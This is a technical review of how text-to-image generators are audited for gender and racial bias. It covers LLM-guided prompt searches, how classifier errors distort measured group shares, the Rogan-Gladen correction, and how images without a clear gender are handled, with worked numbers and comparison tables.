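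On two newer generators, the biased instruction produced a higher share of men than the search did. The share was 0.81 on Flux, compared with at most 0.68 for the search, and 0.79 on Stable Diffusion 3.5, compared with 0.71. Plitsis and colleagues caution that the searches on these generators used one sample per candidate. In an earlier version of the paper, they tested the effect of the number of samples on Stable Diffusion 1.5. At λ = 100, going from ten samples to one lowered the male share from 0.92 to 0.85 and the female share from 0.67 to 0.55. A seven-point loss would account for most of the gap on Stable Diffusion 3.5 but only about half of the gap on Flux. The search may work better on these generators with more samples, but nobody has yet shown that it outperforms the biased instruction.

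The search can change both the occupation and the description, so the table doesn't show which of them causes the skew. A further experiment in the earlier version fixed the occupation and let the search write only the rest:

| Occupation | Men: unguided | Men: search | Women: unguided | Women: search |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Artist | 0.62 | 0.77 | 0.34 | 0.70 |
| Doctor | 0.67 | 0.82 | 0.33 | 0.78 |
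| Engineer | 0.73 | 0.84 | 0.21 | 0.68 |
| Librarian | 0.53 | 0.75 | 0.39 | 0.75 |
| Nurse | 0.40 | 0.61 | 0.52 | 0.87 |
| Scientist | 0.69 | 0.83 | 0.29 | 0.64 |

For each of the six occupations, the search found some descriptions that produced a majority of men and others that produced a majority of women. An audit that uses only the name of an occupation would miss this.

Plitsis and colleagues also compared the words in guided and unguided prompts. For each word, they took the average male share for prompts that contained it and subtracted the average for prompts that didn't. "Screens", "saxophone" and "focusing" were associated with men, and "library", "garden" and "cozy" with women. These differences are correlations. Prompts that mention a saxophone usually describe a jazz musician, so the figure for "saxophone" also reflects the occupation. The guided prompts contained many words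 that the unguided ones never used, so the search did more than repeat Mistral's most common stereotypes.

The results for race are weaker. In the earlier version, a search for prompts that yield Black people on Stable Diffusion 1.5 raised their share from 0.06 to 0.32 at λ = 100. The share rose only from 0.16 to 0.19 on the fine-tuned model and stayed at 0.24 under DiffLens. Unoptimised, curated occupation prompts yielded 0.23 on the fine-tuned model and 0.40 under DiffLens. The search can therefore miss the most skewed prompts, because it covers only those that begin with the given opening and have a reasonably high probability under the language model. A failed search provides little evidence about prompts outside that range.

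### When the search selects classifier errors

Suppose the steering classifier overcounts men in some prompts and undercounts them in others, and the errors average to zero. In a random sample of prompts, these errors would leave the overall male share unchanged. A search for high male scores selects more of the prompts with overcounts, so the errors no longer cancel.

Let σ_m be the standard deviation of the true male share between prompts, and σ_e that of the classifier's error. If the two are unrelated and roughly normally distributed, the expected error in the score of a selected prompt is

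expected error = [ σ_e² / (σ_m² + σ_e²) ] × (score − average score)

If σ_m is 20 percentage points and σ_e is 10, the fraction is 0.2. A prompt that scores 30 points above the mean then produces images that are, on average, 24 points more male than the mean, and the other six points are classifier error. Generating more images per candidate doesn't reduce this error, because the same wording produces the same kind of error each time. It reduces only the part of the score that comes from random noise, which new images at the evaluation stage remove anyway.

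A second classifier can remove the six points of inflation if its errors are unrelated to those of the first. If the two classifiers' errors have the same spread and a correlation of ρ, ρ × 6 points remain. At ρ = 0.5, these prompts would measure as 27 points more male than average instead of 24.

The correlation may be fairly low, because one classifier uses activations and was trained on generated images, while the other uses faces and was trained on photographs. However, both divide people into men and women and may rely on the same cues, such as hair length or make-up, so both could misclassify a short-haired woman in overalls. Plitsis and colleagues report no accuracy for either classifier on their images and no human labels, so the correlation is unknown.

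Shen and colleagues observed a similar problem when they fine-tuned Stable Diffusion to produce a gender balance according to a classifier. When they changed the U-Net, the network that removes noise, some images received one gender label although the people in them looked like the other gender. The evaluation used a separately trained classifier, but the version with changes to both the U-Net and the text encoder still got the best bias score, 0.17, compared with 0.23 for the version with changes to the text encoder alone. The researchers could find the problem only by looking at the images. Training can alter the fine texture of an image, but a prompt search can only choose among images that the unmodified generator already makes, so it probably exploits classifier errors less.

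The separate classifiers can also reveal a bad search. Plitsis and colleagues compared their method with PEZ, which adjusts tokens directly to raise the steering classifier's probability and has no language model to keep the text readable. One of its prompts was "nurse kerala matplotlib tbody". In the earlier version, the share of Black people in Stable Diffusion 1.5 images was 0.04 with PEZ prompts meant to increase it, compared with 0.06 with unguided prompts. Either PEZ raised the steering score without changing the people in the images, or it failed to raise the score. The published results don't include the steering scores, which would show which happened.

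The biased instruction provides the best evidence that classifier errors don't explain most of the main result. On Stable Diffusion 1.5, the prompts written with that instruction produced images with a 0.85 proportion of men, although no classifier had helped to select the prompts. The evaluation classifier may still mislabel some of the images, but selecting prompts with the steering classifier can have inflated only the further rise to 0.91. For women, the search adds 20 points to the biased instruction's result, so there is more room for inflation. At five seconds a face, one annotator could label the 1,000 images behind each figure by hand in under an hour and a half.

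### Prompts that give the attribute away

Adding a pronoun is an easy way to raise the score. "Her" is a common word, so it lowers P(s) only slightly, and it makes the generator draw a woman almost every time. The instruction not to mention gender works only through P(s), so a larger λ weakens it.

The results fit this explanation. On Stable Diffusion 1.5 and its two debiased variants, at most 1% of the unguided prompts were attribute-revealing, compared with 10% to 22% at λ = 100. On SDXL at λ = 200, the share was 36%. It also varied with the language model. In the earlier version, searches for women on Stable Diffusion 1.5 at λ = 100 produced 8% attribute-revealing prompts with Qwen3 8B, 16% with Mistral and 36% with Llama 3.2 1B, a much smaller model that follows instructions less reliably.

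Plitsis and colleagues used a language model to help remove such prompts, yet one of their printed examples describes a doctor "deeply committed to her patient's well-being". The filter may not have failed, since the example comes from a hand-picked set and they don't say whether they filtered that set. The results table is also ambiguous. It gives a female share for PEZ on Stable Diffusion 1.5 even though the filter rejected all of those prompts, so at least that share must include rejected prompts.

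The effect on the main results is limited, however. If the male share of 0.91 still included the 17% of prompts that the filter flagged, and all of those produced only images of men, the remaining prompts would average 0.89. The same calculation for women lowers their share from 0.66 to 0.60. Neither correction would change the conclusion that the search finds strongly skewed prompts.

Cues other than pronouns and names are harder to classify. One prompt describes an engineer serving cake in "a red dress accessorized with a pearl". The generator drew women, but most human illustrators would probably do the same. Another prompt, for a Baltimore police officer, produced images of Black people. Most residents of Baltimore are Black, so whether this counts as bias depends on the target distribution. Phrases like "focusing intently" or "thoughtful" give much less reason to expect a man, so a skew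 toward men is better evidence of a stereotype. A filter that only separates revealing prompts from the rest puts the red dress and the thoughtful expression in the same category.

Some prompts are also unlikely to come from a user. Printed examples include a scientist "rugbyging over a complex laboratory equation" and an engineer with "transpherist specs". When the language model GPT-5 rated the plausibility of prompts, the average fell from 3.76 to 2.60 under the search. Plitsis and colleagues cite the prompts' low perplexity to support their claim that the prompts "may be entered by a typical user". At λ = 10, the search prompts for men on Stable Diffusion 1.5 have a perplexity of 53, against 96 for the human-curated ones. This shows a weakness of the measure, since machine-written text scores as more natural than the prompts people chose. Perplexity does separate readable sentences from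 the output of PEZ, which scores above 1,300.

### Existence and prevalence

The search found prompts that produced 91% men and others that produced 66% women on the same generator. If the image labels are correct, the results show that prompts with opposite skews exist. The figures are not estimates of whom the generator usually depicts, because the search selected each set of prompts to favour one group.

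That can be worth knowing even if the prompts are rare. One search produced a prompt for a "violent crime suspect in a police precinct", and the generator produced images of Black people. A developer would want to fix this even if only one user in a million asked for such an image. The search can also test the claim that a debiased model is balanced for all prompts, because a few confirmed counterexamples would refute it.

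Confirming an example takes more than ten images. If a prompt truly yields 75% men, ten images will all show men about 6% of the time, so among 100 such prompts, about six would appear to yield only men. Publishing the most extreme examples therefore exaggerates the skew. For example, two prompts in the published lists describe a medical professional in a lab coat in a modern hospital. The one holding a stethoscope is listed as male-biased, with 67% men, and the one holding a clipboard as female-biased, with 30% men. With about ten images each, chance alone could produce that difference. A new batch of a few hundred images per prompt would show whether the stethoscope matters.

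To measure how common the skew is, an auditor needs prompts that represent ordinary use, such as a random sample from a service's logs. The search could supply hypotheses for such a study. Plitsis and colleagues report that adding "with intense focus" to a prompt for a scientist raised the male share from 65% to 95%. An auditor could count how often users write similar phrases, then generate images for those prompts with and without the phrase. The difference in male share, multiplied by how often such phrases appear, would estimate how much they shift the overall male share.

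Plitsis and colleagues argue that, despite the influence of the outside models, the method "expands the possibilities of bias detection and mitigation". They see it as a complement to debiasing, since developers could add the discovered prompts to their training data or use them to spot failures that curated tests miss. They point out that auditors can replace the classifiers with more fine-grained ones. The argument is sound as long as people check the discovered prompts before anyone relies on them. A false alarm then takes only a few minutes of labelling to correct. It is harder to correct the opposite error, in which the steering classifier doesn't recognise a group in some setting. The search will then tend to discard prompts that yield that group there, and no one will see the images that would reveal the mistake.

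## How classifier errors change a measured share

Classifier errors can distort an audit even when nobody searches for prompts. Two attribute classifiers can agree about most of the people in a set of images and still report very different group shares. An appendix to *Word-Level Explanations for Analyzing Bias in Text-to-Image Models* gives an example from 2023. The researchers generated images from the prompt "a respected doctor at the hospital" and reworded versions of it, then cropped 140 people from the images. CLIP and DeepFace labelled each person male or female, and their labels matched 84% of the time.

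The published table treats DeepFace's labels as the reference. It gives no total for CLIP, but the total follows from the printed figures:

- DeepFace labelled 13 people female, which is 9% of 140.
- CLIP's recall for women was 0.92, so CLIP also labelled 0.92 × 13 ≈ 12 of these people female.
- CLIP's precision for women was 0.36, so those 12 were 36% of everyone CLIP labelled female. That makes 12 / 0.36 ≈ 33 people, or 24% of 140.

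An audit of the same people would therefore report 9% women with DeepFace and 24% with CLIP. The classifiers disagreed about 22 people, and CLIP labelled 21 of them female. If the disagreements had split evenly, the two shares would have been identical, and agreement would still have been 84%.

The researchers conclude that CLIP is "largely unbiased" and that the observed bias comes from the image generator. The table supports the claim about the generator better than the claim about CLIP. Both classifiers labelled at least 76% of the people male, so the generator probably drew mostly men. But if DeepFace's labels are correct, CLIP made 21 errors in one direction for every error in the other, which is a strong bias. If DeepFace's labels are wrong, CLIP may be unbiased, but its agreement with DeepFace isn't evidence of that. The comparison includes no human labels to show which classifier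 was right.

Other tests suggest that DeepFace made many of the errors. On celebrity photographs, CLIP labelled about 4% of men as women. At that rate, it would mislabel about 5 of 127 men, rather than 21. *Spatially Gated Demographic Steering for Debiasing Multi-Person Text-to-Image Generation* (2026) reports that, on 1,832 generated faces, CLIP's gender accuracy was above 99% and DeepFace's was 93%. However, the prompts for those faces stated the gender, which probably made them easier to label than the face of a doctor whose gender was not stated.

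### The two-group formula

Let p be the true share of women in a set of images, A0 the group accuracy for women and A1 the group accuracy for men. Correctly labelled women contribute p × A0 to the measured share of women, and mislabelled men contribute the rest:

measured share = p A0 + (1 − p)(1 − A1)

This is the identity from the first section for two groups, with the same group accuracies for every prompt. Subtracting p gives the error:

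error = (1 − p)(1 − A1) − p(1 − A0)

The error in the measured share of women is the fraction of images in which a man is labeled "woman", minus the fraction in which a woman is labeled "man". The mistakes cancel when these fractions are equal, however many mistakes there are. For a given classifier, this happens at only one true share of women, (1 − A1) / (2 − A0 − A1). The classifier overcounts women below that share and undercounts them above it. If it is equally accurate on both groups, the errors cancel at 50% women. If DeepFace's labels of the doctors were correct, CLIP's accuracy would be 0.92 on women (A0) and 0.83 on men (A1), and its errors would cancel only for a generator that draws 68% women.

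A classifier usually overcounts a rare group because the common group has many more people to mislabel. Suppose 5% of the people pictured are women and the classifier labels 95% of each group correctly. Correctly labelled women then make up 4.75% of the people, and men mislabelled as women make up another 4.75%, so the measured share of women is 9.5%, nearly double the true one. Similarly, a generator that never draws men can appear to draw some. Wei and colleagues measured 95.1% women for SANA, which is about the share they would have measured if the generator drew only women and the classifier recognised 95% of them.

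Classifiers with the same average accuracy can misstate a share by different amounts and in different directions. All three classifiers in this table have an average accuracy of 95%. The last four columns show the share of women each would measure.

| Accuracy for women | Accuracy for men | True share 5% | True share 20% | True share 50% | True share 80% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 95% | 95% | 9.5% | 23% | 50% | 77% |
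| 100% | 90% | 14.5% | 28% | 55% | 82% |
| 90% | 100% | 4.5% | 18% | 45% | 72% |

If A is the average of A0 and A1, the error can be split into two parts:

error = (1 − A)(1 − 2p) + (A0 − A1) / 2

The average of the two group accuracies determines only the first part, which pulls the measured share towards one half. The second part is half the difference between those accuracies, and it shifts the measured share by the same amount whatever the true share is. Overall accuracy on a test set is even less informative, because it also depends on the mix of groups in the set. If 90% of the test images show men, a classifier that labels everyone a man scores 90%.

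When the target is equal shares, a classifier that misclassifies both groups at the same rate makes a skewed generator look fairer than it is. Different error rates can make the generator look less fair than it is. *Do Existing Testing Tools Really Uncover Gender Bias in Text-to-Image Models?* (2025) compared seven automated detectors of gender bias with manual labels. Some overestimated the bias, by up to 26.95%.

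Comparisons between generators are more robust. If the group accuracies are the same for two generators, the constant part of the error drops out:

measured difference = (A0 + A1 − 1) × true difference

For any classifier that does better than chance, the factor is between 0 and 1, so the measured difference is too small but has the right sign.

### A test on hand-labelled images

To find out how large these errors are, Teo and colleagues collected human labels for about 9,000 images from each of two face generators, StyleGAN2 and StyleSwin, and about 2,000 images from Stable Diffusion, prompted with the four neutral phrases they compared. The face generators are GANs, an older type of model that here produces faces without a text prompt. Four crowd workers labelled each image, and the researchers used the majority label. All four workers agreed on 97% of the GAN images and 99% of the Stable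 Diffusion images. The researchers left out images that the majority found unidentifiable, so the results apply only to faces that people can label easily.

The researchers then measured the shares as an ordinary audit would, averaging a classifier's results over 30 random batches of 400 images. One classifier was ResNet-18, an image-recognition network they trained on celebrity photographs. On photographs not used in training, it labelled 94.7% of women and 98.3% of men correctly, an average of about 97%. Women made up 64.2% of the StyleGAN2 images by the crowd workers' labels, but only 61.0% by the classifier's.

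Teo and colleagues report this as a relative error of 4.98%, because 3.2 points is 4.98% of 64.2. Relative errors depend on which group the auditor reports. The same 3.2 points is 8.9% of the true share of men, so percentage points are easier to compare.

Their results for hair colour confirm that average accuracy isn't enough to predict the error in a measured share. ResNet-18 and the larger ResNet-34 both labelled black hair with an average accuracy of 88%. Black hair appeared in 64.3% of the StyleGAN2 faces, but ResNet-18 measured 59.9% and ResNet-34 measured 56.6%. ResNet-34's error was 7.7 points, compared with 4.4 for ResNet-18, because it was worse at recognising black hair, the more common class, and better at recognising other colours.

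With Stable Diffusion, CLIP instead overcounted women for all four phrases, because it labelled nearly all women correctly but mistook about 2.5% of men for women. The error was largest for "an individual", the phrase with the lowest share of women, where CLIP measured 20.3% women instead of 18.6%. For "a person", with 54.8% women, it was off by less than a percentage point.

Teo and colleagues also tested classifiers on real photographs, which they drew in fixed proportions so they knew the true share. When 90% of the people had black hair, ResNet-18 measured 80.3%. When half did, it measured 50.0%, although it still mislabelled more than a tenth of each group. An auditor who checked this classifier only on a balanced set would see no error in the share.

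### Are the published fairness gains real?

The 4.98% error is larger than several improvements that earlier papers reported for debiasing methods. Teo and colleagues list relative gains of 2.35%, 0.75% and 0.32%, and argue that the measurement error casts doubt on such results.

This comparison overstates the problem when the same classifier measures the generator before and after debiasing, because most of the error then cancels. In their own re-evaluation, they trained one GAN normally and another with importance weighting, which gives some training images more weight to balance the groups and is the method behind the 2.35% gain. The classifier measured the larger group's share as 72.7% without the method and 68.0% with it. After correction for classifier error, the shares were 73.8% and 69.0%. Both generators were more skewed than they had seemed, but the improvement was nearly the same,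 at 4.7 points before correction and 4.8 after.

The smallest gains would be hard to distinguish from chance even with a perfect classifier. By Teo and colleagues' calculation, the 0.32% gain is at best a change from 57.57% to 57.43%. An auditor would need close to a million images from each generator to detect a difference that small.

Classifier error can make a comparison unreliable mainly when the debiasing method changes how often the classifier errs. Shen and colleagues noticed mismatched gender labels after fine-tuning, which is a sign of such a change.

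### Correcting the measured share

An auditor who knows the group accuracies can solve the formula for the true share:

p = (measured share − (1 − A1)) / (A0 + A1 − 1)

The numerator removes the women that the classifier would have found in a set of only men. The denominator undoes the shrinkage. For StyleGAN2 and ResNet-18, the calculation is:

1. The classifier mistakes 1 − 0.983 = 0.017 of men for women.
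2. Subtracting this from the measured share gives 0.610 − 0.017 = 0.593.
3. The denominator is 0.947 + 0.983 − 1 = 0.930.
4. The corrected share is 0.593 / 0.930 = 0.638.

The true share is 0.642, so the correction reduces the relative error from 4.98% to 0.62%. Applying the same steps to both ends of the measured 95% interval, 0.602 to 0.618, gives a corrected interval of 0.629 to 0.646, which contains the true share, unlike the measured interval.

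The correction also brought the estimates from different classifiers into agreement. The table shows the four classifiers that Teo and colleagues used to measure the share of women in the StyleGAN2 images.

| Classifier | Accuracy for women | Accuracy for men | Measured share | Corrected share |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-18 | 0.947 | 0.983 | 0.610 | 0.638 |
| ResNet-34 | 0.932 | 0.976 | 0.596 | 0.634 |
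| MobileNetV2 | 0.938 | 0.975 | 0.607 | 0.637 |
| VGG-16 | 0.801 | 0.919 | 0.532 | 0.636 |

An auditor using VGG-16 would have called this generator nearly balanced. After the correction, all four results are within one percentage point of the true share. For the four Stable Diffusion phrases, the correction reduced the average relative error from 5.75% to 0.44%.

The intervals are suitable for testing whether the correction recovers a collection's true share, but they are a poor guide to what new images would show. Thirty batches of 400 make 12,000 draws, more than any of the three labelled collections contains, so some images must be drawn more than once. The corrected interval for "an individual" extends only half a point either side of the estimate, but if that phrase had about 500 images, sampling error alone would be over three points.

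Calibrating the classifier doesn't replace the correction. Calibration adjusts a classifier's confidence scores so that, for example, 80% of the labels it gives with 80% confidence are right. Teo and colleagues tried three calibration methods on a classifier that labels faces as attractive. The average relative error in the measured share was 12.4% without calibration and between 10.1% and 14.5% with it. The correction reduced the error to 2.0%. The calibration method that improved the confidence scores most left the error at 12.4%, because it changed the classifier's confidence but not its labels.

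Epidemiologists have used this formula for decades. Walter Rogan and Beth Gladen published it in 1978 to estimate how common a disease is from an imperfect screening test. In their setting, the measured share is the fraction of people who test positive, A0 is the test's sensitivity and A1 is its specificity. Teo and colleagues derived the formula from their own statistical model and named their method CLEAM. Their extension to more than two groups needs a full table of how often the classifier mistakes each group for each other group.

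### What the correction costs

Dividing by A0 + A1 − 1 magnifies random error along with the true signal. The variance of the corrected share is the variance of the measured share times 1 / (A0 + A1 − 1)². For ResNet-18 the factor is 1.16, so an auditor needs 16% more images to get the same precision. For VGG-16 it is 1.93, so the auditor needs nearly twice as many images. With a classifier that labels 60% of each group correctly, the auditor needs 25 times as many. If A0 + A1 = 1, the labels contain no information about the group and the formula divides by zero.

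The correction is more worthwhile in a large audit than in a small one. With 100 images, sampling error is so large that a classifier error of three points hardly matters. With 10,000 images, the margin of sampling error is one point, so leaving the three-point error uncorrected would make the result wrong by more than that margin.

The group accuracies are themselves estimates. If an auditor measures A0 on n0 images of women and A1 on n1 images of men, and then audits n generated images with a measured share of m, the variance of the corrected share is approximately

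[ m(1 − m)/n + p² A0(1 − A0)/n0 + (1 − p)² A1(1 − A1)/n1 ] / (A0 + A1 − 1)²

CLEAM's interval leaves out the last two terms in the brackets, which is reasonable only if the validation set is very large. If an auditor had measured ResNet-18's accuracies on 100 images of each gender, those terms alone would give a margin of 3.2 points either way, as large as the error that the correction removes. With 1,000 images of each gender, the margin would fall to one point.

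*On the limits and opportunities of AI reviewers* (2026), a study of AI-written reviews of scientific papers, shows how to include this uncertainty. GPT-5.4 judged whether pairs drawn from different reviews were similar, and the researchers used the Rogan-Gladen formula to correct the share of similar pairs. They had measured the model's sensitivity on 70 pairs and its specificity on 94. To calculate an interval for the corrected share, they repeated the correction 10,000 times, each time resampling the papers and drawing new values for the sensitivity and specificity.

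If the measured share is smaller than 1 − A1, the corrected share is negative, which is impossible, so they set it to zero. This could easily happen in an image audit. If a classifier labels 96% of men correctly, the corrected share of women is negative whenever the measured share is below 4%, and Gupta and Brown measured 2% for pilots in Stable Diffusion 3 Medium. A slightly negative result can come from chance, but a strongly negative one means that the accuracies used in the correction are wrong for those images.

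### When the accuracies come from other images

Auditors often measure a classifier's accuracy for each group on labeled photographs, because these already exist. The correction to the measured share then depends on whether the classifier is equally accurate on generated images.

Suppose ResNet-18 recognised only 91.7% of the women in the generated images, three points less than in the photographs. The measured share of 0.610 should then be corrected to 0.593 / 0.900 = 0.659. An auditor who used the 94.7% from the photographs would report 0.638, which is 2.1 points too low but still closer than the uncorrected share. If the three-point drop affected men instead, the correct share would be 0.626, and the reported share would be 1.2 points too high. An error in the recognition rate assumed for a group shifts the corrected share by roughly the size of the error times that group's true share.

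When a group is rare, a wrong estimate of the classifier's accuracy for the common group can undo most of the correction. In the earlier example, 5% of the people were women, the classifier was 95% accurate for both groups and the measured share was 9.5%. If the auditor believes that the accuracy for men is 98%, the corrected share is 8.1%, so more than two thirds of the error remains.

The correction can also introduce an error where there was none. If a classifier makes no mistakes on the generated images and measures 80% women, an auditor who assumes 97% accuracy for both groups will change this accurate figure to 81.9%.

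Teo and colleagues checked the assumption on their own data. For gender, the classifiers' accuracies on GAN images differed from those on photographs by at most 1.7 points across four classifiers and two generators. Using the accuracies from the generated images reduced the average relative error for StyleGAN2 only slightly, from 0.90% to 0.68%. However, the test was favourable because the GANs were trained on the same collection of celebrity portraits as the classifiers, and crowd workers had already filtered out the unclear faces.

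The gap was larger in a less closely matched case. Lafargue, Claeys and Loubes (2025), in *Fairness is in the details*, compared the FairFace classifier's labels with those of three human annotators and found a gender accuracy of 97.17% on celebrity photographs and 94.46% on faces from a commercial GAN. *Spatially Gated Demographic Steering for Debiasing Multi-Person Text-to-Image Generation* reports more than 99% for FairFace on the newer generators Flux and Stable Diffusion 3.5, again with the gender named in the prompt. A three-point misstatement in either direction is therefore realistic. The safest source of group accuracies is a hand-labelled sample of the images being audited.

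Even accuracies measured on images from the right generator can give a wrong result, because the formula assumes the same error rates for all images of a group. If a classifier often mislabels women in hard hats, its average accuracy for women will be too high for images of engineers and too low for those of ballet dancers, though it may be right for the two together.

### How recent audits handle the error

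The correction is not standard in audits of image generators. *BiasIG* (2026), a benchmark for social biases, checks its classifier against human experts but then calculates the group shares for each prompt directly from the classifier's labels. Other recent audits argue that their findings are too large for classifier error to explain.

The measured share can't differ from the true share by more than the fraction of images that the classifier mislabels. *Newer Is Not Fairer* reports that one author labelled 50 randomly chosen images by hand and agreed with DeepFace on 48. Because the sample is small, DeepFace might still mislabel as many as 14% of all the images. The measured share of men was 76.4% overall, so the true share would be about 62% even in the worst case. Gupta and Brown are therefore right that classifier error can't explain their main result. Their results for single occupations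 are much less certain. The share of women among their images of pilots was seven points below the share in the US workforce, which is well within the possible error, and two disagreements are too few to estimate separate accuracies for men and women.

The limit also applies to total variation distance. Wei and colleagues found distances of 0.23 to 0.81 between the racial mix of their images and the world population. They argue that FairFace would have to mistake a large proportion of non-White faces for White ones to produce distances this large. If FairFace's race accuracy on their images is near the 95% to 96% measured in the 2026 test of generated faces, the distances could be off by about 0.05 at most, and their conclusion holds.

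Mucher and colleagues report average distances from US census data of 0.310 for Flux Schnell and 0.312 for Imagen 4 Fast. They acknowledge that their classifier, Gemini 2.5 Flash, labelled more people Hispanic than either of their two human annotators did, which makes the distances less accurate. The difference of 0.002 is too small to rank the two generators.

Lafargue and colleagues adjust for classifier error when they test whether a set of faces matches a target distribution, such as equal shares of men and women. They replace a fraction of the classifier's labels, equal to its error rate, with random labels drawn from the target distribution. They repeat this many times and use the median result of the statistical tests. Across 135 tests, this adjustment raised the number of sets that passed from 6 to 20.

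This procedure makes the audit more cautious without making the share more accurate. In the StyleGAN2 example, ResNet-18 would mislabel about 4% of the images. Replacing 4% of its labels with coin flips would move the measured share from 0.610 to 0.606, while the true share is 0.642. The classifier's errors already make the generator look more balanced than it is, and the random labels add to that. An auditor who wants to avoid false accusations may accept this, but the test will miss some real biases.

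## Images that have no clear label

The formulas for classifier error assume that every image shows a person whom viewers would place in one group. But a generator prompted for "a photo of one real person who is loyal" may draw no person at all, and with "ambitious" in place of "loyal" it may draw someone from behind. The percentage an auditor reports for each group depends on whether they drop such images, keep them in a separate "uncertain" category, or make the classifier assign them to a group anyway.

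*Do Existing Testing Tools Really Uncover Gender Bias in Text-to-Image Models?*, by Lyu, Yang and colleagues, measures how much this step matters. They ran 100 prompts on three generators, with 20 images per prompt on each, for a total of 6,000 images. The generators were Stable Diffusion XL (SDXL), Stable Diffusion 3 Medium (SD3) and Dreamlike Photoreal 2.0. Every prompt asked for "one real person" and added a profession, a personality trait, an activity, an object or a place. Two annotators labelled the images separately and then discussed their disagreements. Their Cohen's kappa was 0.86, on a scale where 0 is the agreement expected by chance and 1 is perfect agreement. They could not settle on a gender for 12.48% of the images.

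| Generator | Men | Women | No clear label | Men among clear images |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SDXL | 68.8% | 12.9% | 18.3% | 84.2% |
| SD3 | 72.8% | 20.0% | 7.2% | 78.4% |
| Dreamlike | 48.9% | 39.2% | 12.0% | 55.5% |

Men made up a larger share of all images from SD3 than from SDXL, but a smaller share of the images with a clear label. A classifier that must label every image could report anything from 69% to 87% men for SDXL, even if it labelled every clear image correctly, depending on how it labelled the unclear ones. For SD3 the range is 73% to 80%.

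The share of all images that show a man measures how often a user will see one. An auditor needs the share among images with a clear label to measure how often the generator depicts men when it depicts someone whose gender is recognisable. This second measure is closer to what most bias audits are meant to find, but it means little unless the auditor also reports how many images were left out.

*Analyzing Quality, Bias, and Performance in Text-to-Image Generative Models* (Masrourisaadat, Sedaghatkish and colleagues, 2024) reports results with and without the images whose gender was uncertain. Five people judged images made from 88 prompts chosen to test gender stereotypes. They counted 45% men, 25% women and 30% uncertain for Stable Diffusion, and 14% men, 6% women and 80% uncertain for DALL-E Mini, a small early generator. As a share of all images, the gap between men and women is 20 points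 for Stable Diffusion and 8 for DALL-E Mini. Without the uncertain images, DALL-E Mini looks more skewed, with 70% men compared with 64% for Stable Diffusion. That difference could be chance, because with 16 images per prompt, at most about 280 of DALL-E Mini's images had a clear gender.

### Groups of people and prompts that drop out

Audits need a separate rule for images with several people. In *A Large Scale Analysis of Gender Biases in Text-to-Image Generative Models* (2025), Girrbach and colleagues drop an image if it shows no person, if nobody's gender is clear, or if it shows at least one man and one woman. They keep images of single-gender groups and ignore background figures whose gender is unclear.

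Dropping mixed groups removes the most balanced images. Suppose half of a prompt's images show a man and a woman together, and the other half show one person, who is a man 70% of the time. An audit that drops the mixed images would report 70% men, but counting every person gives 57%.

The alternative rules also give different results in practice. On prompts for two people, Shen and colleagues' fine-tuned model had a gender score of 0.26 when they counted only the largest face in each image and 0.18 when they counted all faces. For three people, the scores were 0.26 and 0.16. The scores for the original Stable Diffusion differed less, at 0.46 and 0.43 for two people and 0.48 and 0.42 for three.

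Girrbach and colleagues also exclude a whole prompt for a generator when fewer than 100 of its 200 images remain after filtering. This hardly affects occupation prompts, of which 574 of 575 remained for the generator Flux. Of the 500 object prompts, however, only 395 remained for Flux and 476 for Stable Diffusion 3.5 Large. An average over each generator's remaining object prompts therefore compares the two on different prompts, unless the auditor uses only the prompts that remained for both.

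### Seven classifiers on the same 6,000 images

Lyu and colleagues ran seven published classifiers on their labelled images and compared the results with the human labels. Three of the seven use CLIP:

- Plain CLIP labels every image as male or female.
- CLIP-Prob first removes images without a detected face, then drops every image for which CLIP's confidence in the gender is below 90%.
- CLIP-Uncertain removes images that look more like an object than a person and gives CLIP "uncertain gender" as a third option.

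BLIP-2, a vision-language model, answers a question about the person's gender. Face++ is a commercial face-analysis service. MiVOLO locates a person and estimates their gender. FairFace needs a visible face. The researchers then used what they had learned to build an eighth classifier, CLIP-Enhance.

The last three columns of the table show the mean absolute difference between the shares of men and women in each prompt. Face++ could not label the images from SD3.

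| Classifier | Clear images kept | Unclear images removed | Accuracy on clear images kept | SDXL | SD3 | Dreamlike |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Human labels | – | – | – | 0.752 | 0.730 | 0.631 |
| CLIP | 100% | 0% | 95.5% | 0.686 | 0.701 | 0.600 |
| CLIP-Prob | 19% | 98% | 98.2% | 0.820 | 0.794 | 0.801 |
| CLIP-Uncertain | 66% | 45% | 78.3% | 0.813 | 0.764 | 0.718 |
| BLIP-2 | 64% | 38% | 96.6% | 0.796 | 0.755 | 0.662 |
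| Face++ | 98% | 71% | 91.6% | 0.768 | – | 0.594 |
| MiVOLO | 99% | 15% | 94.0% | 0.759 | 0.716 | 0.613 |
| FairFace | 98% | 72% | 95.8% | 0.763 | 0.726 | 0.596 |
| CLIP-Enhance | 98% | 83% | 97.1% | 0.756 | 0.721 | 0.628 |

CLIP-Prob has the highest accuracy but produces some of the worst bias scores. It overstates Dreamlike's bias by 26.95% and ranks Dreamlike as more biased than SD3, although Dreamlike is the least biased of the three generators according to the human labels. CLIP-Prob's developers reported 98% agreement with human labels, and this test confirms that figure for the images the classifier keeps. But it discarded about 4,250 of the 5,251 clear images, and the accuracy figure excludes them.

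Plain CLIP has the opposite problem. It gave a gender to all 749 images that the annotators couldn't label, and it understated the bias of all three generators. It understated bias most for SDXL, which had the most unclear images, and least for SD3, which had the fewest. This pattern suggests that labeling the unclear images lowered the measured bias, though three generators are too few to be sure.

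A classifier can also abstain more often for one gender than for the other. The published accuracies can show this, because overall accuracy is an average of the accuracies for men and women, weighted by how many of each the classifier kept. BLIP-2 was right for 98.82% of men, 88.33% of women, and 96.56% overall. Those figures are consistent only if men made up about 78% of the clear images it kept, compared with 73% of all clear images by the human labels. BLIP-2 must therefore have kept about 69% of the men and only half of the women.

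If those rates held for a generator that drew equal numbers of men and women, 58% of the images BLIP-2 kept would show men. Its labelling errors would raise the measured share of men to 62%. BLIP-2 and FairFace are almost equally accurate on each gender, but BLIP-2's overall accuracy is higher, mainly because it skips more of the women, whom it mislabels more often than men.

FairFace loses few clear images, but its labels lean towards men. It labelled 98.69% of men and 88.26% of women correctly. By the two-group formula, it would measure an evenly split set as

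0.5 × 0.9869 + 0.5 × (1 − 0.8826) = 0.552

or 55% men. Its errors cancel only when about 10% of the people are women. Among the clear SDXL images, 16% show women, so FairFace should be less than a point off there. For Dreamlike, with 44% women, the same error rates would hide about one woman in ten.

Yet FairFace understated Dreamlike's bias score. When a prompt yields only women, as "nurse" did on Dreamlike, FairFace labels about 12% of them as men, and the prompt scores 0.77 instead of 1. Because many prompts on Dreamlike yield mostly women, these mistakes make its output look more male overall and also make individual prompts look less stereotyped.

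### Right on average, wrong on single prompts

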